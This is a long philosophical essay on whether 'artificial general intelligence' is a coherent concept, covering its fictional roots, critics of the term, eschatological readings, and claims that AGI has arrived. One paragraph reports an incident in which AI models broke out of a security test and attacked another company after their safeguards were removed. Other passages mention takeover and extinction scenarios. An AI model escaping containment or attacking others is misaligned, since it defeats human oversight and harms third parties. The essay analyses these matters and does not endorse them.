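In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans retells "A Logic Named Joe", a story his grandfather published in 1946 under the name Murray Leinster. In the story, everyone has a computer, called a logic, on a network that handles banking, newspapers and video calls. One logic, Joe, starts giving helpful answers to any request from anyone, including how to make an undetectable poison or rob a bank. People panic until they work out what to unplug. Joe means no harm, and Leinster's narrator contrasts him with the robots in other stories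 that decide to wipe out humanity, so the murderous machine was already a cliché by 1946.

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is closer to what most people picture. HAL runs a spaceship, talks calmly with the crew, plays chess, reads lips, and kills all but one of them. By this time researchers were supplying ideas to fiction as well as taking them from it. Minsky and I. J. Good, who had defined the ultraintelligent machine three years earlier, both advised Kubrick on the film. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, the two men make a breakthrough in the 1980s that leads to machines like HAL. Researchers still borrow from fiction too. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote a book in 2024 that sorts the rival concepts of AGI using examples from science fiction, because he had no real systems to use, as Amore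 (2025) recounts in *Julian Togelius, Artificial General Intelligence*.

The historical claim that AGI came from science fiction is about half right, because research on general machines also has roots outside fiction. In 1936 Turing described a single machine that, with the right instructions, could carry out any computation that any other such machine could. His proof gave researchers a precise example of generality, and some still rely on it when they argue that brains and computers are general.

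An origin in science fiction wouldn't settle whether AGI can exist. H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine in 1895 and about atomic bombs in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read the later book in 1932, a year before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Only the bombs have been built, and the reason is physics. A fictional origin is still a reason to examine an idea closely, because novelists choose a machine's traits to suit a plot. A villain needs motives, for example, but a computer could do all the work without any. We might therefore expect the concept of AGI to have picked up traits it doesn't need, but that wouldn't make AGI impossible. Evans knows of no law of physics that AGI would break, but he says nobody has a coherent theory of what general intelligence is, and he calls AGI a thought experiment, or perhaps a placeholder.

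### The case that nothing answers to the name

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks there is nothing for such a theory to describe. In a Santa Fe Institute seminar abstract, she wrote that claims about AGI once had "the cast of speculative fiction" but now guide policymakers around the world. She urges scientists to help drive the concept of general intelligence out of research, as they did with phlogiston and the aether, the supposed medium of light waves. In a post reproduced in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, she argues that a richer scientific frame can better explain anything the concept once explained. According to the blog, that frame divides intelligence into many capabilities, which can be present in different ways.

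Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, reaches a similar conclusion by questioning how general people are. He said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our sense of being general is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that evolution made humans good at the tasks their survival depended on, and that we overlook the rest because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, plays chess badly compared with a computer program that isn't particularly hard to write.

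In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) describes AGI as undefinable and unlikely ever to be a useful concept. According to a summary of a later NYU Tandon feature, *AGI's ETA*, he also calls it a convenient fiction. He argues in his book that nobody can test for general intelligence if it means the capacity to solve all possible problems, and that tests of how well a system learns particular things usually measure something too narrow to count as general intelligence.

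In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) focus on how the term AGI serves the people who use it. They call it "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and argue that companies choose definitions to suit their finances. Their best example is a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft measured AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit.

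None of these critics states the whole case, but their points fit together into one argument:

1. "General intelligence" means either the ability to do every possible task or the breadth of ability that people have. Nobody has established a third meaning.
2. No finite system can do every possible task well.
3. The breadth that people have is not really general. It is a collection of separate capabilities that suited the conditions in which humans evolved.
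4. If no meaning of a term picks out a real and general property, the term names nothing that a machine could have.
5. So "general intelligence" names nothing that a machine could have.

There is good evidence of the confusion behind the first premise. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions. The AGI Society, whose members might be expected to defend the term, concluded a week after Astra's release that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and noted that neither Huang nor Brockman specified one (*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). But misuse of a word doesn't prove that it has no proper use. The leaked $100 billion figure is a bad definition of general intelligence because a narrow machine that only traded shares could make that much.

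The second premise is true, and even LeCun's opponents accept most of it. Its mathematical basis is David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no search method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks could spend almost no energy on each. But the theorem doesn't rule out a method that works across a very wide range of real problems, because its average includes endless problems with no pattern to exploit. The energy argument also assumes that skills don't overlap, whereas learning algebra makes a person better at both physics and accounting.

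### Are people general?

The whole argument therefore depends on the third premise. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialize to some degree. He calls the brain general because, like a Turing machine, it could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also finds it more telling that humans invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

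Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This seems a fair reply to Hassabis's appeal to Turing, since a capacity that would take a billion years to use hardly counts as one. It is a weaker reply to anyone who defines general intelligence by what people manage in an ordinary lifetime. Carlsen's being worse at chess than a program doesn't help their argument either, because it concerns how well he performs, and a person can be mediocre at many things and still be general.

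Most writers on AGI take people as the standard example. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* says that humans are usually seen as the textbook case, although it questions whether intelligences can be ranked on a single scale. Four academics, three of them at the University of California San Diego, made the assumption explicit in a 2026 *Nature* commentary, introduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* In a passage quoted in Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast*, they assume that humans have general intelligence, as they think Turing would have. They don't require a machine to do every cognitive task, because no individual person can, as Erika Johnson explains in UC San Diego's account of the commentary.

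Goldfeder and colleagues consider this circular, because it defines generality in human terms and then uses humans as the model of it. But people often fix the meaning of a word by pointing at examples, as they did with "water" long before anybody knew its chemistry. If "general intelligence" means the kind of versatility people have, then people have it, and what remains to be discovered is how it works and what else has it. Someone who insists that human versatility isn't *truly* general is objecting to the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters when it names the goal of a whole field, and that the word has led researchers to try to copy humans. That may be a good reason to choose a different goal, but it doesn't show that "general intelligence" refers to nothing.

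Vallor's comparison with phlogiston has a similar limit. Chemists proposed phlogiston as a hidden cause of burning and dropped it when oxygen explained burning better. If somebody proposed general intelligence as a single ingredient that makes people clever at everything, a better account of the separate capabilities could make it redundant too. But most definitions of AGI describe what a machine can do, much as "physically fit" describes what a body can do. Physiologists explain fitness through the heart, lungs and muscles, which vary separately, but that doesn't mean there are no fit people. The word still refers to something even though fitness comes in degrees, has no agreed cut-off, and sometimes neither of two athletes is fitter.

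4gravitons compares AGI to the word processor. Scientifically, handling words is many different jobs, but we all know roughly what a word processor is, and it transformed offices once it could do enough of a secretary's work. Likewise, AGI could name a machine that does enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring somebody. Vallor could accept this and still be right that general intelligence explains nothing in cognitive science.

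So the third premise fails for anyone content with a descriptive, graded concept, and the conclusion fails with it. But using people as the example leaves unclear which of their features a machine would have to share, because people are conscious and have wishes as well as being versatile.

### HAL without an inner life

To separate the features, suppose engineers build a machine with all of HAL's competence. It flies the ship, finds faults, holds a conversation, beats the crew at chess and deals with emergencies nobody planned for. But it feels nothing and has no goals of its own. It works on whatever the crew asks and stops when they tell it to.

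Anyone who denies that this machine has general intelligence can't name a task that HAL could do and the machine can't, so they must think that general intelligence requires an inner life or a will. The astronauts in the film could not have established whether even HAL had an inner life. When a television interviewer asks about HAL's emotions, one of them answers that HAL acts as if it has them, because its designers wanted to make it easier to talk to, but that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

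The definitions from 1997 to 2007 mostly lead to the same judgment of the machine. Gubrud, who did not require consciousness, would ask whether it could replace people in industry and war. Nilsson asked whether machines could do people's jobs, so this one would score lower for lacking hands but not for lacking feelings. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition Goldfeder and colleagues quote. The agent needs goals, but someone else can supply them. Adding consciousness or a will of its own to any of these definitions makes it harder for a machine to qualify.

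Goertzel and Pennachin's definition is the exception, because it requires some self-understanding and autonomous self-control. The machine could pass if self-understanding means reporting its own condition and predicting its own mistakes, as a ship's computer would have to, but not if it means being aware of itself. Autonomy is harder to judge, because the machine can run the ship for months without instructions but never decides the purpose of the voyage. A critic who requires some independence of purpose can therefore cite the book that gave the field its name, though the book offers less support for requiring feelings and none for requiring malice.

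Vallor believes the standard moved the other way. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she writes that for decades AGI meant a machine equivalent to a human mind, and that OpenAI led the way in moving the goalposts when it defined AGI by economically valuable work. Her evidence is an IBM passage that mentions "a self-aware consciousness", but the passage describes strong AI, and "AGI" appears in her quotation in square brackets. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* distinguishes the two and says that a conscious machine with average human intelligence would be both. Her complaint that OpenAI's charter leaves out everything people do that has no market price is stronger, since the early definitions that asked for broad competence didn't restrict it to paid work.

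Eryk Salvaggio raises a deeper objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), which traces the claim that AGI has arrived to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. If functionalism is false, a machine without an inner life might only simulate thinking. Goldfeder and colleagues mention this possibility but set it aside because nobody has a test for subjective experience that could guide engineers. It may still be true, and may matter a great deal for how people should treat such machines. But the early definitions were mainly about what a machine could do, and a machine that perfectly simulated flying a ship could still fly one to Jupiter if it were connected to the controls.

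Several critics also separate having a will from being competent. LeCun says that wanting to dominate and being intelligent are "two different things", and Togelius writes in his book that building a system that acts as an agent is a choice. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, apply the same distinction to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In response to reports that the models had gone rogue, the article argues that they lacked the intentions of human agents, and that OpenAI had trained them to persist, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks without enough supervision. If that is right, a machine can do some of what made HAL frightening without wanting anything. It would also be hard to tell from the outside whether a very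 persistent machine has its own goals, so this condition is nearly as difficult to check as consciousness.

### Which claims move the goalposts

The claim that AGI came from fiction concerns who first thought of the idea. It does not shift the goalposts for general intelligence, because whether a machine meets a criterion does not depend on who proposed it.

Someone who says that "AGI" refers to nothing because the term has no definite meaning is denying that there are any goalposts. If they are consistent, they can't be raising the bar, but they also can't say that today's machines fall short of it. Togelius comes close to saying both that the term has no definite meaning and that today's machines fall short. An article he wrote with Hattiangadi and four others argues that nobody knows how to achieve AGI, since anyone who did would have done so already. This treats AGI as a definite thing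 that doesn't exist yet, although as a co-author he may not have chosen every sentence. His book also uses AGI, for want of an agreed definition, to mean systems significantly more generally capable than any we call AI today. If "today" means 2024, the standard is fixed and a later machine could meet it. If it means whenever the book is read, the standard rises with every new machine and none can ever meet it.

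Vallor's position is more consistent than it may look, because a person can say that a concept refers to nothing and still object when a company changes its definition. Chemists knew what phlogiston was supposed to be, even though it doesn't exist. LeCun and his co-authors propose a replacement for AGI, a machine that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do and can also handle tasks we can't do. Although this is harder to achieve than most versions of AGI, they are not shifting the goalposts either. They give it a new name, and they prefer it because people are specialized, a reason that doesn't depend on how any machine has performed.

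Adding the fictional bundle of traits raises the bar for AGI, unless the definition already included autonomy or self-understanding. Whether someone is shifting the goalposts depends on what they accepted earlier. A follower of Searle who has required a real mind since 1980 is not shifting them, but someone who would once have accepted HAL's competence, and began to require feelings only when machines became competent without them, is. Many people probably never considered competence and feelings separately, because films showed them together. Scientific American remarks that when models began to solve PhD-level problems, nobody armed for battle with the robots as films had predicted. Viewers who expected HAL may not have recognized a machine that could do some of the same work without showing resentment.

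## AGI as an eschatological concept

Other critics think AGI is more like the Second Coming than like a film robot. In their view, people who talk about AGI mostly mean a day when everything changes, and argue about its date much as believers argue about when the world will end.

Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world and what comes after it. In the wider sense used here, an eschatological concept describes a final event that ends ordinary history, in salvation or catastrophe. Berliner Gazette's *Artificial Revelations Between Enchantment and Enhancement* notes that most eschatologies include both, because a new order follows the destruction of the old one.

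Critics say that four features of eschatology carry over to AGI: there is a single threshold, it is always near, crossing it transforms everything, and the result is either paradise or ruin. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), an essay for MIT Technology Review, collects examples of all four. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Heaven that "there will be a before and an after". Katja Grace, whose organization AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, said that people imagine AGI as an event. Hassabis expects "maximum human flourishing" and the colonization of the galaxy. Yet in 2023 he, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

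Definitions based on ability imply none of this. If AGI means a machine that can do the work of most professions as well as a typical person, it could arrive gradually, in a decade when little else changes.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Long before anyone used the term AGI, some researchers expected machines to take over. In a 1951 radio broadcast quoted by Heaven, Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He hinted at only one mechanism, that the machines could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

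In 1965, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, supplied a better mechanism. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

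Good's argument needs another premise, because ability grows explosively only if the gains get bigger. His definition guarantees that the first machine is a better designer than we are, but not that each improvement is even as large as the last. If the first machine adds one unit of ability, the second half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds two units, however many generations follow.

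I. J. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it, so his paper contains both the salvation and the threat. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the event its best-known name. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the Singularity because our existing models of the world would stop working beyond that point. He thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye" and surprise even the researchers who caused it. He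 considered human extinction possible, though he could also imagine a universe full of benevolent gods.

All four features are there. But Vinge knew the obvious complaint, made earlier by the writer Charles Platt, that enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years. He therefore gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also did what few prophets do and described what we would see if it were not coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and nothing would ever "wake up". Processor clock speeds did stall in the middle of that decade, mainly because faster chips ran too hot, but total computing power kept climbing, so the sign was ambiguous.

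Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to follow in 2045. He and the roboticist Hans Moravec also hoped that people would copy their minds into machines, which would spread through the cosmos and live forever.

### The critics' case

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books on robotics and AI, which rely on the authority of science instead of scripture. In his comparison, uploading a mind corresponds to gaining a purified body. His 2010 book of the same name traces these beliefs in the wider culture.

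The parallel fits Moravec and Kurzweil closely. It fits Good much less well, because his argument doesn't mention escape from the body, and a reader with no religious background can follow every step. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci claims more than a resemblance, saying that such beliefs result from Judaeo-Christian ones. That may be true of their popularity, but it is harder to show that Good's argument about machines designing machines has a religious origin.

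Geraci has another objection that doesn't depend on religion. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he imagines software that can answer your email for you, and asks whether that would make it a person or make you obsolete. He says it might, but it might only mean that we have come to expect less of our dealings with one another. He thinks it probably wouldn't mean that immortal robots are about to succeed biological life, and he thinks advocates of godlike machines underestimate the size of that leap.

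The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race for AGI to more recent movements. In 2024 they grouped these under the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements share some members and hopes, such as indefinite lifespans and settlement of the stars, and Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. They quote Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, as predicting in 2010 that we would develop a scientific "future magic" far beyond our present understanding. A guide by the organization Globaia repeats the quotation.

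The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, is more interested in who benefits from such promises. It argued in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other aim. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, dismissed data centres' effect on the climate, arguing that people aren't organized to solve climate change, so AGI has a better chance. According to the institute, people who made earlier promises to fix social problems with technology at least had to explain how. It adds that investment keeps flowing because AGI is always on the horizon, and calls AGI an "ever-shifting goalpost".

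*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), written for the University of Pennsylvania's policy centre Perry World House, shows that the vocabulary of the end times can describe opposing views of AI. Theologians call the final event the eschaton, and whatever holds it back the katechon. For Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, the katechon would be an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The investor Peter Thiel instead fears that alarm about AI will lead to a global tyranny, which he calls the antichrist, and looks to military competition and AI-enabled surveillance to hold it back.

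Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, also accuses writers on AGI of contradicting themselves. One book he discusses, co-written by Henry Kissinger, predicts that AI will determine world order and that it will also destabilize everything. Leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence, yet machines will kill with almost no uncertainty. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Lindsay says, writers on AGI can predict whatever they like. But these pairs of predictions are not strictly contradictory. The same technology could fill the world with convincing forgeries and make missiles more accurate. A forecaster can also predict either paradise or ruin without contradiction by saying what would lead to each, as the scenario *AI 2027* tries to do with its two endings.

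### Two arguments from the end times

The eschatological reading supports an argument for people who are waiting for AGI and another for people who think the wait is foolish. A believer can say:

1. AGI is the machine whose arrival transforms the world.
2. No such transformation has happened.
3. So no present system is AGI.

A critic can say:

1. Talk about AGI works like belief in the end times. Believers announce a date, the date passes, and they announce another.
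2. If believers can always renew the date, nothing that happens can prove them wrong.
3. A claim that nothing could prove wrong does not describe anything a machine could be shown to have.
4. So AGI is not a standard that a machine could meet.

Some good evidence supports the critic's first premise. The twentieth century ended without the machine Good had predicted. Heaven reports that when GPT-5 disappointed people in the summer of 2025, believers postponed their predicted dates for AGI instead of asking whether it was attainable. He compares this with a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal and, when some of them died, decided that the dead must have done something wrong. A senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because the company couldn't recruit from Wall Street trading firms if it were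 further off, and there would be no point in joining if it were closer.

This isn't true of everyone, though. Vinge's deadline has not passed yet, and Kurzweil repeated both of his dates in 2024, nearly two decades after he published them. Careful forecasters should also change their forecasts after a bad result. It is suspicious when someone's confidence that AGI will come never falls, however many results disappoint them. One weak model would not be enough to test for that, and "believers" are a group whose members may have held different views all along.

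The argument fails more clearly at the next two steps. Someone who keeps changing the date of a forecast may make the date impossible to refute, but the event they are predicting can still be definite. In the late 1950s Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took four decades, but everyone could tell when Deep Blue won. People have predicted that fusion power is a few decades away for most of our lifetimes, yet engineers know what it would mean for a fusion plant to supply power to the grid.

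So the critic's conclusion applies only to people who have never said what AGI must be able to do. Sutskever, for example, is said to have led OpenAI staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!", which names no ability that could be tested. But Müller and Bostrom require a machine to perform as well as a typical human in most professions, which could be tested at any time.

### Rao's charge against the believers

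In June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the writer Venkatesh Rao directed the complaint about goalposts at believers in AGI. *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (Rao, 2021) describes AGI as an "eschatological leap of faith". Rao says believers expect a series of mottes, the modest claims they can defend, to add up to the bailey, the bold claim they want to make.

Each motte is presumably a real achievement, such as a program that wins at Go or translates well. The bailey is the machine that ends history. A believer presents the Go program as a step towards that machine, and a sceptic replies that winning at Go isn't general intelligence. The believer then accuses the sceptic of moving the goalposts. Rao regards this accusation as the believers' big achievement, because it makes their leap from the small claim to the large one look like the sceptic's lack of vision.

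Rao's account fits many disputes, but it cannot clear sceptics in general, because whether a sceptic has shifted the goalposts depends on what they said beforehand. A sceptic who always thought a machine that won at Go would be impressive but narrow has not shifted the goalposts, and the believer who accuses them of it is at fault. But a sceptic who said that only a general intelligence could win at Go did state a criterion, and needs an independent reason for dropping it, as Hofstadter had for chess.

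He also compares the hope for AGI with the belief that improving aeroplanes will eventually turn them into time machines. The comparison works well against the bailey, because a machine that answers more questions each year is not obviously getting closer to ending history. It works badly against AGI in the sense of broad competence, because language models became broader as engineers improved them, whereas improvements to aeroplanes have brought them no closer to time travel.

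Rao might reply that breadth of this kind isn't generality. He says that humans aren't general intelligences either, and that computer scientists have a clear concept of a machine that can compute anything computable but no comparable concept for intelligence. This reply returns to his claim that "AGI" refers to nothing, which is false if the word describes the versatility people have. His position is consistent, though, and he can't have raised his standard for AGI because he never set one.

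### One machine in two worlds

The believer's argument is valid, and its second premise is true so far, so the argument is sound only if AGI is whatever transforms the world. Some hard-headed people say something similar. The AI Now Institute quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that the real benchmark is "the world growing at 10 percent".

Engineers in two hypothetical worlds finish identical machines that can do every job a person can do at a computer, and do it well. In one world, companies adopt the machine, and the economy changes beyond recognition within a few years. In the other, the government bans the machine the day it is finished, and it stays switched off in a locked building.

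If AGI is the machine that transforms the world, the first machine is AGI and the second, which its government has banned and locked away, is not. If that government then lifted its ban, the second machine would be on its way to becoming AGI even though nobody had altered it. Most people would instead say that it had been AGI all along and the government had stopped anybody from using it, just as a vaccine can be effective before it is approved.

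People who ask whether a machine has general intelligence want to know about the machine rather than its surroundings. Many other useful words do depend on surroundings. For example, ecologists call the same plant invasive in one country and harmless in another because "invasive" describes what a plant does to a place.

A better objection is that the two machines would not stay identical. The one in use could well learn from its work and become far more capable than the one in the locked building. But a test of ability would detect that difference, so the definition still doesn't need to include the effects.

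An effect-based definition also makes AGI hard to regulate. A law that bans or licenses AGI needs to apply before the machine has changed everything. Under the believer's definition, a laboratory that had finished building the machine could truthfully say it had no AGI, because the machine had not yet had those effects.

Defining AGI by what the machine could do if people deployed it fixes this problem. General intelligence is then a disposition, like the solubility of sugar that nobody has put in water, and both machines qualify. The definition has to state the conditions, since almost any system "could" do a job if engineers rebuilt it first. Crash ratings for cars also depend on stated conditions, and testers can assign them before any real accidents happen.

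Ajeya Cotra, who writes about forecasting AI, distinguishes what AI could do from what it has been deployed to do, and deliberately defines her milestone by deployment. In early 2026 she proposed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to stop arguing over AGI and instead forecast a "completely self-sufficient AI population". By this she means a set of AI systems, with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. The milestone has not been reached if an AI system would be capable of this when deployed throughout the supply chain but has not been deployed that way, perhaps because people still maintain the power stations.

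This is sensible for her purpose. She wants to know when AI systems could survive without us, because misaligned systems that killed everyone before then would also destroy themselves. The answer depends on how many robots exist as well as how clever the software is. The ability to survive without us would be a poor definition of general intelligence, but she doesn't offer it as one.

### Quiet years as evidence

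A similar but more reasonable argument than the believer's is that if a machine could do most jobs, companies would be using it and we would notice, so it probably can't. Here the missing effects are evidence about the machine's ability, but they aren't part of the definition of ability.

The strength of the evidence depends on what we would expect to see if the machine were capable and if it weren't. In an invented example, an observer thinks a new machine is equally likely to be able or unable to do most jobs. If it can, they put the probability of large economic effects within five years at 80%, and if it can't, at 10%. Five years pass without such effects. The probability that the machine was capable and there were no effects was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the probability that it was incapable and there were no effects was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The observer should now put the probability that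 the machine is capable at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%.

If the government had banned the machine, the chance of large effects might be 10% whatever the machine could do. The same years without large effects would then leave the observer at their original 50%. The absence of large effects is evidence about what the machine can do only when people are free to use it and have had time to.

People disagree about how long adoption takes. Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt new abilities within a couple of years, because it is lightly regulated and keen on automation. On her view, a few years without much change in that industry would be considerable evidence that AI lacks those abilities. Hospitals and courts are likely to be slower. Someone who expects them to take decades has less reason to conclude anything from the economy looking ordinary a month after a launch.

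Whether someone has shifted the goalposts can depend on whether they treat economic change as evidence of AGI or as part of its definition. Suppose a person accepted an ability-based standard in 2015 and now says that AGI can't have arrived because the economy looks the same. Their standard hasn't changed if they mean that machines with the claimed abilities would have had more effect, but they have added a requirement if they mean that nothing counts as AGI until the economy changes.

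Anyone who wants to talk about AI's effects can already use an honest term, "transformative AI". In Karnofsky's sense, transformative AI has to change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, but it need not be general. The machine in the locked building would rightly not qualify, because the term describes a change in history. If we replace "AGI" with "transformative AI" in the believer's argument, every line of it is true, but it is no longer evidence about whether Astra or any other system has general intelligence.

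### How AGI merged with superintelligence

I. J. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all connected the great change with machines far more intelligent than humans. Vinge thought that if people could build a machine equal to a human, more intelligent ones would follow shortly, but he considered "superhumanity" the essence of the Singularity. Kurzweil put sixteen years between human-level machines and the Singularity. The final event in this tradition is therefore the arrival of superintelligence. It remains to be explained when people began to associate that event with AGI.

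Arguably, AGI was an eschatological concept from the start. Goertzel told Musser that the pioneers of the 1990s and 2000s fully expected AGI to become superintelligence, and he himself wrote about future magic. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called MIRI.

But expecting one thing to lead to another is different from using the same word for both. Parents expect a child to become an adult, but they don't mean "adult" when they say "child". If AGI had already meant superintelligence, the pioneers' prediction that AGI would become superintelligence would have been empty. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition doesn't require anything superhuman either. Shane Legg, who suggested the term to Goertzel, told Heaven that he had no especially clear definition and was thinking of AGI "more as a field of study, rather than an artifact", so he wasn't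 using the term for an event to be awaited.

Agüera y Arcas says that many people now use AGI to mean superintelligence. This is one executive's impression, not a count of usage, but recent writing supports it. In Good's argument, a very intelligent machine causes the intelligence explosion. In Heaven's summary of what believers expect, AI becomes good enough to improve itself, and the resulting explosion produces AGI. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, but by AGI he means a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. He might give a different number for a machine that matches a typical office worker.

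People who expect superhuman machines to follow human-level ones within a few months have little reason to use separate terms for them. Using one term for both also benefits anyone raising money. Hanna and Bender observe that people use the term AGI to evoke "awesome power", much as they used "AI" before marketing weakened its effect.

The word "superintelligence" may also be losing its specific meaning. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, announced in 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving". Because President Trump had begun to use the word for artificial intelligence in general, the article has to explain that Wang meant a self-improving AI far beyond the best human minds.

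On this evidence, the hopes and fears are older than the term AGI, and many of its first users shared them but did not include them in the term's meaning. The requirement of a world-changing event or superintelligence came later. Someone who has always used AGI to mean superintelligence has a stricter definition than the people who named the field, but isn't shifting the goalposts by saying that Astra falls short.

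### What the resemblance can show

People who work on the risks of AI often hear that they belong to a doomsday cult. Thelot (2026) concludes in *The AI Apocalypse* that the prophesied AI apocalypse is no different from those of earlier ages, and that the warnings are therefore more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties than as a guide to policy.

One reply is that the resemblance between belief in AGI and religious belief about the end of the world doesn't show what a machine can do. People tend to use apocalyptic language when they face something very large. Robert Oppenheimer said that after the first nuclear test, which succeeded, he thought of an ancient line from Hindu scripture about Death, the destroyer of worlds. People would probably talk this way about both real and imaginary dangers, so their language is weak evidence of whether a danger is real.

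David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless we stop building it, replied more aggressively. When Heaven suggested that AGI sounded like an article of faith, Krueger called that "completely backwards" and said that the faith lay in believing AGI won't happen. He admitted that nobody knows for sure, but saw no obvious reason why it wouldn't. This repeats the critics' mistake, because calling sceptics believers, like calling researchers prophets, is not an argument about machines. The lack of an obvious obstacle is also weak evidence that AGI will arrive within five years.

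The resemblance does affect how far we should trust what people say about AGI. Vallor told Heaven that the idea of giving birth to machine gods is very flattering to the ego. Rao suspects that clever people overrate cleverness, which would lead them to fear and worship a machine that had more of it. If a belief makes people feel important, and perhaps makes them rich, we should want more evidence than their word. In the autumn of 2026, a young researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill us all. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists at the time assumed the people building the technology must know best, and hardly asked where their claims came from.

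That is a fair reason to discount testimony, including that of a company president who announces the AGI era. The article then argues that the real counter-argument concerns how the claims are framed, not the probabilities. But a true claim can be framed in a flattering or frightening way, and the only way to find out whether it is true is to look at what the systems do. Heaven, despite his comparisons with cults, says he isn't dismissing the "often jaw-dropping results" that believers in AGI have achieved.

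## The argument that AGI has already arrived

Some people think those results already amount to AGI. Their argument relies on the plain meaning of "general", as the opposite of "narrow", and on what language models do, rather than on a new theory of intelligence.

### Tasks nobody planned for

In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, based their case on tasks that a model's designers never considered. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections, recommended treatments and did nothing else. In their view, even a system that does several jobs is narrow if engineers chose all the jobs in advance. Language models differ because of in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the user's request without any further training. A user can invent "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters,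 and ask for some. ("Wet" and "dry" would do.)

The two also mention the range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input the models can handle, but consider in-context learning especially meaningful. It extends a model's range from what was in the training data to anything a user can describe.

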